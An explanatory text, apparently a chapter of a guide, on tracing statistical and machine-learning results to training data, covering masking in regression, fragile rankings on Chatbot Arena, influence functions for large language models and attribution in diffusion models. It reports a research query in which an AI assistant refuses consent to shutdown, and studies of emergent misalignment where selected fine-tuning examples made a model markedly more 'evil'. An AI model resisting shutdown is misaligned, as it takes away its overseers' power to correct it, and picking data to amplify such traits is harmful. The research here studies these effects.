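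### Decision-tree ensembles

Many models for tabular data, such as the bank's, are ensembles of decision trees, which sort observations by a series of yes-or-no splits. A split can't change gradually from testing income to testing debts, so methods based on gradients don't apply directly. Retraining still works, and Hammoudeh and Lowd count leave-one-out and Feldman and Zhang's subsampling among the methods that suit any type of model. Tree ensembles are also often quick to train. If each takes five seconds, training 2,000 takes less than three hours.

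Researchers have also adapted the faster methods to boosted trees, which add small trees one after another to correct the remaining errors. LeafInfluence adapts the influence function, and BoostIn adapts TracIn. Both keep the splits fixed and estimate only how the values at the ends of the branches would change. They would therefore miss the influence of a borrower like Eve, whose record mattered because it decided which split came first.

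## Small groups of observations that decide a result

A group of observations can determine a result even if removing any one of them changes almost nothing. The earlier five-point regression shows this if we add a copy of its last point. The x values are then 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 and 10, the y values are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, and the least-squares slope is 0.375.

| x | y | Residual | Leverage | Externally studentized residual | Cook's distance | Slope without it |
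|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.83 | 0.37 | −1.83 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.21 | 0.28 | −0.30 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.04 | 0.18 | 2.28 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 10 (each copy) | 5 | −0.21 | 0.48 | −0.35 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

A single point at x = 10 had a Cook's distance of 17.25. With two copies of that point, each has a distance of about 0.07. Removing one copy moves the slope only from 0.375 to 0.4, while removing both moves it to 1.0. Each copy hides the effect of the other, which statisticians call masking.

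The reverse problem, swamping, occurs when bad observations make good ones look suspicious. Suppose the two points at x = 10 are recording errors. The other four lie on the line y = x, but the one at x = 4 has a studentized residual of 2.28, above the usual cutoff of 2. The one at x = 1 has the largest Cook's distance. An analyst who deleted the flagged point at x = 4 would lose a good observation and keep both bad ones.

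The leverages explain the masking. Each copy has a leverage of 0.479, so its leave-one-out error is −0.208/(1 − 0.479) = −0.4. When two identical rows are removed together, the divisor is 1 minus the sum of their leverages, or 0.042, and the error becomes −0.208/0.042 = −5. The two copies account for 96% of the weight in the prediction at x = 10, so if only one is removed, the other keeps the line close to where it was.

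### Searching for the most influential set

The most influential set is the group of a given size whose joint removal changes a result most. Finding it by testing every group is rarely possible. With 400 observations, there are more than a billion groups of four, and refitting a model without each group in turn would take over 33 years at one second per fit.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, proposed a shortcut that needs only the original fit and one refit:

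1. Choose the result to test, such as the sign of a coefficient or the end of its confidence interval.
2. Use the influence function to give each observation a score for that result.
3. Sort the scores and take the observations that push the result most strongly in the direction of interest, up to a limit such as 1% of the data.
4. Add up their scores to estimate the effect of removing them all.
5. Remove them and refit the model.

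A trial of about 16,500 households in Mexico tested whether access to microcredit (small loans) raised the profits of household businesses. Households offered access earned an estimated $4.55 less per two weeks than the others, with a standard error of $5.88. One household had a score of 4.95, so removing it was expected to raise the estimate to about $0.40, and refitting the model without it gave that result. Removing 15 households gave an estimate of $7.03 with a standard error of $2.55, which would normally count as a significant benefit.

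The household's profit must have been extreme to move the average by almost $5. If the two groups were the same size, its profit was about $41,000 away from its group's average over two weeks. But the single-household result overturns less than it seems to, because the original estimate was smaller than its standard error and did not establish whether the effect was positive or negative.

A sign change in the refit proves that the result is fragile, even if the scores used to choose the set were rough. If the sign stays the same, the search may have missed a set that would change it. The refit therefore gives a lower limit on how far the result can move, but not an upper limit.

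This proof assumes that the same data always give the same fit, as in linear regression. For a neural network, the change must also exceed the usual variation between training runs.

In some models the scores are too inaccurate to guide the search. Broderick and colleagues also fitted a hierarchical model to seven microcredit trials to estimate how much the effect varied between countries. They looked for the 0.5% of observations whose removal would most reduce one measure of that variation. The scores predicted that removing these observations would lower the measure's logarithm from −2.3 to −4.1, but refitting without them raised it to −0.15. *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal* (Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to Bayesian models fitted by random simulation, where even one refit can be slow. The method was again accurate for linear regression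 but unreliable for some hierarchical models.

### When adding up scores fails

The method also fails on the six-point data. The influence function gives each copy at x = 10 a score of 0.013, so it predicts that removing both would raise the slope from 0.375 to about 0.40. Removing them actually raises it to 1.0. The point at x = 4 has the same score as the copies, so a program that selects the two highest-scoring points may choose x = 4 and one copy. The refit would then give a slope of 0.4, which would not reveal the error.

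Replacing the scores with the exact effects of single deletions helps a little. These effects are 0.025 for each copy and 0.016 for the point at x = 4, so sorting by them finds the right pair, and refitting without that pair shows the change. The predicted slope is still only 0.425, because the prediction adds the two single-deletion effects, and their sum doesn't equal the effect of deleting both points together.

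Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) proved in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* that this gap can be as wide as possible. In a regression without an intercept, they moved two neighbouring points further out together. As the points move out, the sum of their exact single-deletion effects shrinks to zero, while the effect of removing both approaches a value that depends on the rest of the data and can easily reverse the sign of the estimate.

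The problem also occurs in real data. In measurements of two genes in 65,539 mouse brain cells, the fitted slope between the genes is 0.536, but removing 172 cells (0.26%) turns it slightly negative. Neither way of adding up scores found a set that changed the sign, even with a limit of 656 cells.

A greedy search found the 172 cells. It removes the observation with the largest exact effect, refits the model, recomputes every effect and repeats. In the six-point data, it removes one copy at x = 10, which reveals the effect of the other, and then removes that one too. For 75,000 simulated observations with 50 features, the greedy search took 76 seconds, while the influence scores took 0.03 seconds. The greedy search was the only method that passed all the tests by Huang, Burt and colleagues. For linear regression, they recommend using it and also plotting the data.

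Greedy search can also fail because of masking. With a third copy of the point at x = 10 and a limit of three removals, removing one copy raises the slope by only 0.009, while removing the point at x = 4 raises it by 0.022. The search therefore removes the points at x = 4, 3 and 2, in that order, and ends with a slope of 0.44. Removing the three copies would have given 1.0. Three points out of seven is a large share, and Huang, Burt and colleagues found no realistic data set in which the exact version of the search failed when the limit was 1% of the points. But they know of artificial ones, so an unsuccessful greedy search does not prove that a result is robust.

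### Certifying that no small set exists

A proof of robustness has to cover every possible group of observations, including those that no search has tried. For some simple results this is easy. If 100,000 people vote and one side wins by 50,400 to 49,600, removing 800 of the winner's votes produces a tie, and removing any fewer votes leaves the winner ahead.

A comparison of two averages, as in the microcredit trial, is nearly as easy. The 15 households whose removal would most raise the estimated benefit are always those with the lowest profits in the group offered loans, those with the highest profits in the other group, or a mix of the two. There are only 16 ways to divide the 15 removals between the groups, so an analyst can try them all and get the exact answer.

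Regression with several features is much harder, because removing an observation also changes the leverage of all the others. Moitra and Rohatgi, Freund and Hopkins, and Rubinstein and Hopkins published algorithms that compute a lower bound on the number of removals needed to change a coefficient's sign. If the bound is 50, removing any 49 observations would leave the sign unchanged. Huang, Burt and colleagues left these algorithms out of their comparison because the algorithms don't readily identify a set of observations to remove.

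A successful search gives an upper limit on the minimum number of removals needed to change a result, and a certificate gives a lower limit. In the gene data, the search found 172 removals that are enough. A lower bound of 150 would show that the true minimum lies between 150 and 172, while a lower bound of 3 would be correct but nearly useless. These certificates apply to the sign of a coefficient in linear regression, and none of them gives a comparable guarantee for neural networks.

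### Better estimates for a group that is already chosen

Sometimes the group is known in advance, such as all the records from one hospital, and the analyst only needs to estimate the effect of removing it. *Groups Don't Move as One*, an October 2026 paper, examines what information is lost when the members' scores are added together. A total near zero can mean that no member matters much, or that large effects in opposite directions cancel. The paper reports that sums were less accurate for groups whose members' scores varied more.

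Their correction divides the group into clusters whose members push the model in similar directions, then finds the best multiplier for each cluster's contribution. The multipliers account for the curvature that the loss loses when the group is removed. The influence function ignores this change in curvature, which is also why it underestimates the effect of removing a single high-leverage observation. Without damping, the correction is exact for the pair at x = 10. It multiplies the pair's summed score of 0.026 by 24, which gives the true increase of 0.625.

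In the experiments, even a single multiplier for the whole group gave more accurate estimates than the plain sum. Using two clusters instead of one raised R², the share of variation in the true effects that the estimates explained, from 0.891 to 0.945 for a logistic regression on images of dogs and fish with 30% of the data removed, and from 0.965 to 0.975 for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 1% removed. The groups were random and the true effects came from the proximal Bregman response, so the experiments did not test how well the correction handles worst-case groups or predicts the result of retraining. The correction also doesn't help choose which group to examine.

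### Why large samples can be fragile

Broderick and colleagues argue that the main cause of fragile results is a low ratio of signal to noise, rather than outliers or a badly chosen model. The signal is how far the estimate must move for the conclusion to change. The noise is the standard error multiplied by √n. This product does not shrink as the sample grows, so results from large samples can be fragile too.

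In a vote of 50,400 to 49,600, every vote counts equally, so none is an outlier, and the lead is 2.5 times its standard error. But the lead is only 0.8% of the votes, so removing slightly more than that from the winning side changes the winner. If a million votes were split in the same proportions, the lead would be 8 standard errors, but removing the same share would still change the winner.

In general, removing a fraction of the data can change the conclusion if the signal-to-noise ratio is below a threshold that depends mostly on that fraction. For removing 1% of the data, the threshold is about 0.027 if the influence scores are normally distributed, and at most 0.1 for any distribution. Statistical significance requires a ratio of only 1.96/√n, which is 0.196 for 100 observations, 0.020 for 10,000 and 0.002 for a million. With a million observations, an estimate 20 standard errors from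 zero can therefore still change sign if the 1% removed is chosen to reverse it.

Oregon used a lottery to decide who could apply for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and researchers later surveyed about 23,700 of the entrants. Coverage appeared to improve all seven measures of health, mostly with p-values well below 0.01. Broderick and colleagues could reverse the sign of most of these effects by removing about 0.5% of the respondents. One measure was the number of days on which poor health did not limit people's activities, and removing 10 respondents was enough to make the effect on it statistically insignificant.

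The most robust of the seven outcomes was whether people rated their health as at least good. Its estimate is about 5 standard errors from zero, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 0.033. That is slightly above the threshold for removing 1% of respondents, and changing the sign did require removing 1.18% of them.

Trimming extreme values does not reliably solve the problem. Researchers studying Progresa, a programme that gave cash to poor households in Mexico, also measured whether those households' better-off neighbours spent more. They had already removed neighbours with very high consumption. In the last period studied, removing three more households still made the effect on neighbours statistically insignificant, and removing 30 (0.7%) reversed its sign. For the poor households, whose data needed no trimming, reversing the sign required removing 697 households (6.6%).

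Broderick and colleagues also simulated 5,000 observations from a straight line with normally distributed errors, so the model was exactly right and the data had no gross outliers. When the errors were large relative to the spread of the feature, removing less than 1% of the observations still changed the slope's sign.

Results can therefore be fragile without outliers, but outliers can contribute to fragility by increasing the noise. Removing the one household from the microcredit trial also cut the standard error from 5.88 to 3.19. That household accounted for about 70% of the estimated variance, so an extreme value explains much of the fragility in this case.

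### Two votes that change a ranking

Rankings are especially sensitive to small groups of observations because neighbours in a ranking may be almost equal. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one.

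The site turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the models' scores. This is a logistic regression, so each vote has an influence score for the gap between any two models. The researchers started with the pair closest in score, removed the votes that did most to keep them in order, and refitted the scores.

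| Source of the comparisons | Removals that changed first place | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by a language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, votes by a language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

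Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena made two versions of GPT-4 swap places at the top of the ranking. In both votes, one of these versions had lost to a much weaker model. Such upsets have large residuals and therefore a large influence. GPT-5.1, a later model, compared both pairs of answers and chose GPT-4's each time.

MT-bench's rankings were much harder to overturn. It uses 80 questions written to separate strong models from weak ones, and most of its human judges were graduate students. The researchers suggest that the choice of questions and judges explains the difference, but MT-bench also compares only six models, and the gaps between them may be wider. The size of the gap does matter on Chatbot Arena, where changing the leader originally took two removals. After the researchers removed every vote involving the second-placed model, it took 38 more.

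Accounting for confidence intervals only partly protected Chatbot Arena's rankings from the removal of a few votes. The site also publishes a ranking in which models share a place if their intervals overlap, and removing 29 votes changed which models shared first place.

When the researchers instead removed a random 1% of the votes, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials on Chatbot Arena and in every trial on the other data sets. The Chatbot Arena result suggests that its top two models were practically tied, since even random removal often changed their order. On Search Arena, only a deliberate choice of votes changed which model came first.

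### What to conclude from a fragile result

Removing these observations does not improve the estimate. In the microcredit trial, removing 15 households produced a significant gain, but removing a different 14 produced a significant loss of $10.96. The search chose each set for its effect on the estimate, and the usual standard errors and significance tests don't account for that choice. Broderick and colleagues recommend keeping the full-sample result and reporting its sensitivity beside the standard error.

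The most useful next step is often to read the observations in the set, since there may be only a few. A profit $41,000 away from the average could be the result of a misplaced decimal point, which the analyst should correct whether or not the sign changes. If the value is genuine, the average may be the wrong summary. Broderick and colleagues point out that a farmer cares about the total harvest even if one plant produced all of it, whereas a loan programme that makes one borrower rich and leaves the others destitute has arguably failed. An analyst interested in typical borrowers should compare medians or the share of businesses that made a profit.

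Fragility should lower confidence more for some uses of a result than for others. Broderick and colleagues are mainly concerned with applying results to other populations. Surveys miss some people, and rarely at random. A policy will also reach people who differ from those in the study. If removing 0.5% of the sample can reverse a finding, a modest difference between the sample and the target population might reverse it too.

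The weakness of this argument is that the search selects observations by their effect on the result, and real gaps in data seldom match that selection closely. A survey might miss 5% of people without missing the particular 0.5% whose answers decide the result. The Oregon results are therefore still good evidence that coverage helped the people surveyed, but weaker evidence that it would help a different population. An analyst has much more reason to worry if there is a plausible explanation for why the influential observations would be missing, such as the sickest people not answering, than if all they know is that removing a small set would change the result.

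When the order of two models in a ranking depends on two votes in 57,477, it is sensible to report a tie. Someone choosing between them can ignore the order and choose by price or speed.

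## Tracing large generative models' behaviour to training data

A large language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss on a text is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. The influence function applies to this loss without modification. The query can be an answer the model gave, and a training document has positive influence if removing it would make that answer less probable.

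Tracing a large generative model's behaviour to its training data is difficult because both the model and the dataset are so large. A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries. The gradient for one document has 7 billion entries, which take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the training data may contain more than a billion documents. Researchers therefore approximate the Hessian, compress the gradients and search only a sample of the documents. Each of these steps can change which documents rank highest, and retraining the model to check the result is usually too expensive.

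### Gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues compared three methods that use the same formula:

score = cos(C^(−1/2) ĝ_q, C^(−1/2) ĝ)

Here ĝ_q and ĝ are the compressed gradients of the query and the training text, C estimates the curvature, and C^(−1/2) is the matrix whose square is C⁻¹. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so the score is the influence function with C in place of the Hessian, divided by the two vectors' lengths.

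The length of C^(−1/2) ĝ is the square root of the training text's self-influence. Dividing by this length therefore ranks the texts in the same order as relative influence, which keeps a few high-loss documents from topping every list.

The three methods differ in their choice of C. Plain gradient similarity does not correct for curvature, so C is the identity matrix and the score is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. This is the same as TracIn with a single checkpoint, except that the score is divided by the gradients' lengths.

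TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds C from the gradients themselves:

C = α × (average of ĝ_q ĝ_qᵀ over the queries) + (1 − α) × (average of ĝ ĝᵀ over the training texts)

The correction gives less weight to directions in which most gradients are large. Suppose gradients have only two entries, and the average squared value is 100 for the first and 1 for the second. With α = 0, the correction divides the first entry by 10 and leaves the second unchanged.

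| Text | Gradient | Gradient similarity to the query | Corrected gradient | Corrected similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (10, 2) | | (1, 2) | |
| A | (10, 0) | 0.98 | (1, 0) | 0.45 |
| B | (2, 2) | 0.83 | (0.2, 2) | 0.93 |

Text A resembles the query only in the first entry, which is large for nearly every text. Text B shares the less common feature with the query, so the correction moves it to first place. Including the queries in C also reduces the weight of features the queries have in common, such as a multiple-choice format.

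K-FAC approximates the Hessian more closely. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, there are a million weights, and their curvature table has a trillion entries. For one token, the gradient of these weights is a sᵀ, where a holds the layer's inputs and s holds the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs. K-FAC treats a and s as statistically independent, which allows it to replace the big table with two small ones:

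C ≈ A ⊗ S, where A = average of a aᵀ and S = average of s sᵀ

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying each entry of A by the whole of S. A and S each have a million entries, and correcting a layer's gradient G takes only two multiplications, A^(−1/2) G S^(−1/2). K-FAC also leaves out curvature that links different layers. A refinement, EK-FAC, improves the estimates with another pass through the training data, but Sindlinger and colleagues found that it barely changed the rankings.

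All three methods compress each layer's gradient by multiplying it on both sides by random matrices of ones and minus ones. For example, this could reduce a 1,000 × 1,000 gradient to 16 × 16, or 256 numbers. As with TRAK, too much compression can make an influential text hard to distinguish from irrelevant ones.

Even the way K-FAC is applied affects the rankings. One option is to simplify the query gradients and keep the training gradients at full size. In a small comparison with 16 queries per task, its rankings had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from compressed gradients, although this option found relevant texts nearly as often.

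### Influential texts for a 52-billion-parameter model

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC to compute influence functions for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The previous record was 300 million. To save computation, they covered only one type of layer and searched a fraction of the training data. Some searches considered only texts that shared distinctive words with the query.

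In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down because it "would prefer to continue existing and learning". For a model with 810 million parameters, all 20 of the most influential training texts shared short runs of words with the query but were at best vaguely related to it. One included the claim that a government had "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. Both texts shared the query's theme but few of its words.

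The larger model was still sensitive to word order. Influence fell almost to zero when a training text had the query's key phrases in reverse order. A text that names a city and then its country may therefore have almost no influence on a query that names the country first.

Grosse and colleagues also found that influence was spread over many texts, which suggests that the models' typical answers don't come from memorising a handful of them. They checked their estimates against the proximal Bregman response, not against retraining. The assistant's answer came from a fine-tuned model, while the influence scores came from a model that had only been pretrained. The list for the shutdown query is therefore suggestive, but nobody has shown that removing the science-fiction scene would change the answer.

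### A test with withheld text

To judge whether a list of influential texts is right, researchers need a case where they know which texts taught the model something. Sindlinger and colleagues created such cases in November 2026:

1. Choose a grammatical pattern or a fact, and find every training text that contains it.
2. Train one model on all the data and another without those texts.
3. Keep the queries that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
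4. Score the training texts for each of these queries, and count how many of the top ten are among the withheld texts.

Each grammar query is a pair of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and the model should give the correct one the higher probability. The ranking uses a text's score for the correct sentence minus its score for the incorrect one, which cancels much of the influence of texts that are merely about boys or injuries.

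The models were versions of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The table gives results for the largest training sets. Random guessing would get half of the sentence pairs right. A fact counts as known only if the model picks the right answer under three different wordings, so guessing almost never succeeds on this test.

| Withheld material | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it | Withheld texts in the top ten, best method | Keyword search |
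|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% | worse |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | at most 51% | about equal |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | at most 51% | worse |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% | worse |
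| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% | worse |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar did best on facts. Plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest, so the curvature correction is worth computing.

The keyword search was BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. It scored perfectly on "himself" because the two sentences differ only in that word, so the subtraction leaves a search for sentences containing it, and these are the withheld ones. On facts, keyword search did substantially better without the subtraction. Comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" leaves a search for "France", which returns many sentences that don't mention Paris.

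Someone investigating a real answer usually has no matching wrong answer to subtract. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for the first two patterns and for facts, but the subtraction was essential for "anymore" and "himself".

### What the other retrieved texts were

Many of the top ten texts from outside the withheld group had part of the pattern, so they were not necessarily mistakes. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it links "boy" to a masculine pronoun, which could help a model choose "himself". For "I'm not playing anymore", some texts had a negation without a word like "anymore", or such a word without a negation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, a 2026 study that Sindlinger and colleagues cite, tested such texts directly for 15 grammatical patterns. Removing the most influential sentences that lacked the pattern lowered accuracy more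 than removing the same number at random.

For facts, the other texts were less convincing. With K-FAC and the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten texts mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Others contained a phrase such as "capital of" with a different country or no country.

About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the score's division by length. A single name accounts for much of the gradient of a very short text, so after the division the text can outrank a long article that explains the fact.

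The step that selects queries may include some that one model got right and the other got wrong only because of ordinary variation between training runs. The two models started from the same parameters but saw their data in different orders, and each was trained only once. This is a particular concern for "Which girls ran?", where even the full model was only slightly better than guessing. Only 52 facts for the general corpus and 261 for Wikipedia passed the selection, because most of the facts that the full model knew survived the filtering.

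The methods also searched a sample of 5 million sentences plus the withheld texts for each fact, and the models were tiny by current standards. Facts don't appear to be easy to trace in larger models. *Under the Influence* cites an earlier study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

Finding a document that supports an answer differs from finding the documents that caused it. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier built a test of finding supporting documents from 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, adding reworded versions and misleading articles on similar topics to make word matching less effective. An editor checking a claim needs a supporting document, which can be useful even if the model would have given the same answer without it.

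### Influence on a concept

People often want to trace a tendency, such as flattery or malice, rather than a single sentence. An influence function for one malicious answer also reflects everything else in that answer. For example, one fine-tuned model recommended revenge with a weapon in an answer that also mentioned identity verification and privacy. The influence function traced the answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food.

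Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the query's loss with the strength of a concept inside the model. Researchers can often find a direction v in a layer's activations, or learned features, that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". The strength of the concept is the dot product of v with the activations, f_v = v · a, and the influence function becomes

change in f_v after removal ≈ (gradient of f_v)ᵀ H⁻¹ g

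The training examples that contributed most to the concept are those whose removal would lower f_v the most. For the revenge answer, this method identified examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

To test the rankings by retraining, Kowal and colleagues used emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad answers makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four data sets. Half of each data set was harmless, and the other half contained malicious opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong arithmetic solutions. They then removed the highest-ranked examples, fine-tuned again and had a language model rate how evil the new model's answers were.

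Removing the examples ranked highest by Concept Influence reduced the evil score more than removing those ranked highest by the ordinary influence function, on all four data sets. Training on only the highest-ranked 10% to 20% of examples could produce a model considerably more evil than training on the full data. For insecure code, the score was about 1 out of 100 with the full data and roughly ten times as high with the selected examples.

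Two other methods need less computation and use neither the Hessian nor parameter gradients. The times are for 1,000 training examples, and those for the first two methods exclude preparing the inverse Hessian.

| Method | What it computes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Effect on the loss for a chosen answer | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Effect on the strength of the concept | 1,170 |
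| Projection difference | v · (activations for the training answer − activations for the model's own answer) | 142 |
| Vector filter | v · activations for the training answer | 57 |

Suppose one training answer has a strength of 5.0 along the "evil" direction, and the model's own answer to the same prompt has 4.5. A second training answer has 3.0, and the model's own answer to that prompt has 0. The vector filter ranks the first training answer higher, but the projection difference ranks the second higher (3.0 against 0.5) because training on it would change the model more.

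Both shortcuts worked well when the bad examples were openly malicious. On the arithmetic mistakes, which do not look malicious and which a person reading the data would also miss, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely and the projection difference became less reliable than the influence function.

The methods ranked differently on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on conversations written by volunteers, which raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score with an evil score of 0.8, the best result of any method. But all of these evil scores are close to zero on a 0 to 100 scale, so this test separates the methods less clearly than the artificial data sets do.

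In most such tests, researchers planted the data that causes the behaviour. Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally, instead traced a harmful behaviour that arose on its own when the open model OLMo 2 was trained on people's preferences between answers. To test its rankings of training examples, Goodfire removed the top 30,000, or swapped their preferred and rejected answers, and repeated that stage of training. All of these methods require someone to name the concept first, so they can't find a problem nobody has thought to look for.

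### Attributing an ability to regions of a corpus

Averages over many documents may be informative even if the scores for single documents are too noisy to trust. If the errors were independent with a standard deviation of 1, the average over 10,000 documents would have an error of about 0.01. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the documents share, such as a bias towards short texts.

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used TrackStar to study which kinds of writing support social reasoning in the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3. Its training data, Dolma 3, contains about 1.26 billion different documents. They sorted these into 576 regions, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, then sampled up to 10,000 documents from each region and averaged their TrackStar scores. The project took about 37,000 hours of computing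 on high-end graphics processors.

They repeated the scoring for four tests. SocialIQA has questions about people's motives and feelings, ARC-Challenge tests reasoning about science, one part of MMLU tests knowledge of social science, and another tests knowledge of science and mathematics. The region scores for the last three tests correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86, but with SocialIQA's at only 0.06 to 0.22. SocialIQA's highest-scoring region was literature in the format of customer support, which is rich in dialogue. This region scored 16 standard deviations above the average region for SocialIQA, but below average for the other three tests.

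These are averages per document, so they don't show how much each region contributed in total. The largest region in the corpus is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, so a small region with a very high average can still contribute less in total than a huge one whose documents each have a slight effect.

Matlin and colleagues tested the scores by unlearning, which is further training to remove the influence of chosen documents from a model. For each topic, they unlearned the most influential documents in one copy of the model and random documents from the same topic in another. The table shows how much more accuracy the first copy lost than the second, as a median over 24 topics and three random seeds.

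| Test | Extra loss (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social science | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The scores passed this test only for SocialIQA. For ARC-Challenge, unlearning the supposedly influential documents did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones, so the map of regions for that benchmark has little support. Unlearning is also only a substitute for training without the documents, since it changes a finished model.

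When Matlin and colleagues repeated the study on two other open models, Comma and DCLM, targeted forgetting again did selective damage, but different regions mattered. The link between literature and social reasoning is therefore a finding about OLMo 3 and its data. Ai2, the institute that built OLMo, similarly warns in *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) against reading the result as advice to add more literature.

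This kind of study requires a model whose training data are public, and the evidence is much weaker without them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes a search for documents that strongly activate the internal features behind emergent misalignment. The models' training data were private, so the researchers searched an open corpus that probably resembles those data. They could not tell whether the models had trained on the documents they found, and testing the documents by adding or removing them during training was beyond their budget.

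### When no single image matters

A long list of weak influences may accurately describe how a model produced an output. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) studied this in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They measured how much each generated image would have changed if any one training image had been missing, keeping the prompt and the random noise the same. They call the largest of these changes the counterfactual radius. If it is near zero, no single training image was necessary for the result.

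Measuring each training image's influence on the output directly would take one retraining per image. Dai and Gifford avoided this by building each generator from several separately trained models and averaging their predictions. With four component models, A, B, C and D, six training images can each go to a different pair: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. Dropping A and B removes the influence of the first image but not of the other five, each of which was used to train C, D or both. With 20 components, each image can go to a different set of ten. There are 184,756 such sets, so any one of that many images can be removed without further training.

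They built 24 such generators, with training sets of 256 to 162,770 images. The average radius fell steadily as the training set grew, whether they measured the difference in pixels or in content. The trend was the same when they removed all the photographs of one person or all the works of one artist. They call this decline attribution decay.

In one test, the handwritten digits of MNIST were divided into 96 groups, and one group was removed at a time. Removing about 85 of 8,192 training images changed the output less than removing about three of 256. Each group is the same share of its data set, so the smaller radius is not due only to one image being a smaller share of a larger data set.

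MIT's *When AI art has no author* quotes Gifford as calling this the first exact method for large-scale deletion. It is exact for these combined generators, but most image generators are single models. Each training image is used to train only some of a combined generator's components, which may dilute its effect. The researchers therefore also trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models from scratch, leaving out one image at a time from sets of 256 and 1,024 digits. The radius fell for these models too, but the sets are very small. The evidence from larger sets comes from the combined generators.

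Attribution by resemblance also became less reliable as the training set grew. With 1,336 artworks, the closest match to one generated picture was *Man in Prayer*, attributed to Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and removing Campin's works changed the picture considerably. With 50,000 artworks, the closest match to another picture was a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's works barely changed the picture.

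Dai and Gifford conclude that attributing an output to one image, person or artist is practically impossible for today's image generators, some of which were trained on about a billion images. They extrapolated from training sets several thousand times smaller, and their conclusion applies to typical outputs. Even very large generators reproduce a training image almost exactly at a rate of around one in a million, and such a copy could still depend on the original image.

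Training images may have affected an output even if the radius is near zero, because images can mask one another, as the two copies at x = 10 did in the six-point regression. Dai and Gifford suspect that something similar explains the near-zero radii, since a large training set repeats the same visual features many times. If so, removing near-duplicates could make outputs easier to attribute. Removing a whole group of images can also have a large effect. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) reports that a model trained without the images identified as influential could no longer produce the target image.

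This matters for copyright, where a generator's owner might argue that an output doesn't depend on any particular artist's work. Dai finds the implication ironic: "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is", he told Yavuz (2026) in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*. Yavuz asks what would happen if a developer removed all of David Hockney's paintings from the training data. A model could still learn *A Bigger Splash* from any parodies and photographs of it that remained. A test that removes only an artist's own files can therefore miss a model's dependence on the artist's work.

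To explain one generated image, one can still start with the most similar training images, because a memorised original would be among them. If none is a near-copy, a better candidate explanation is a group of images, such as all the paintings of Italian landscapes, which one can test by removing the whole group from the training data at once.

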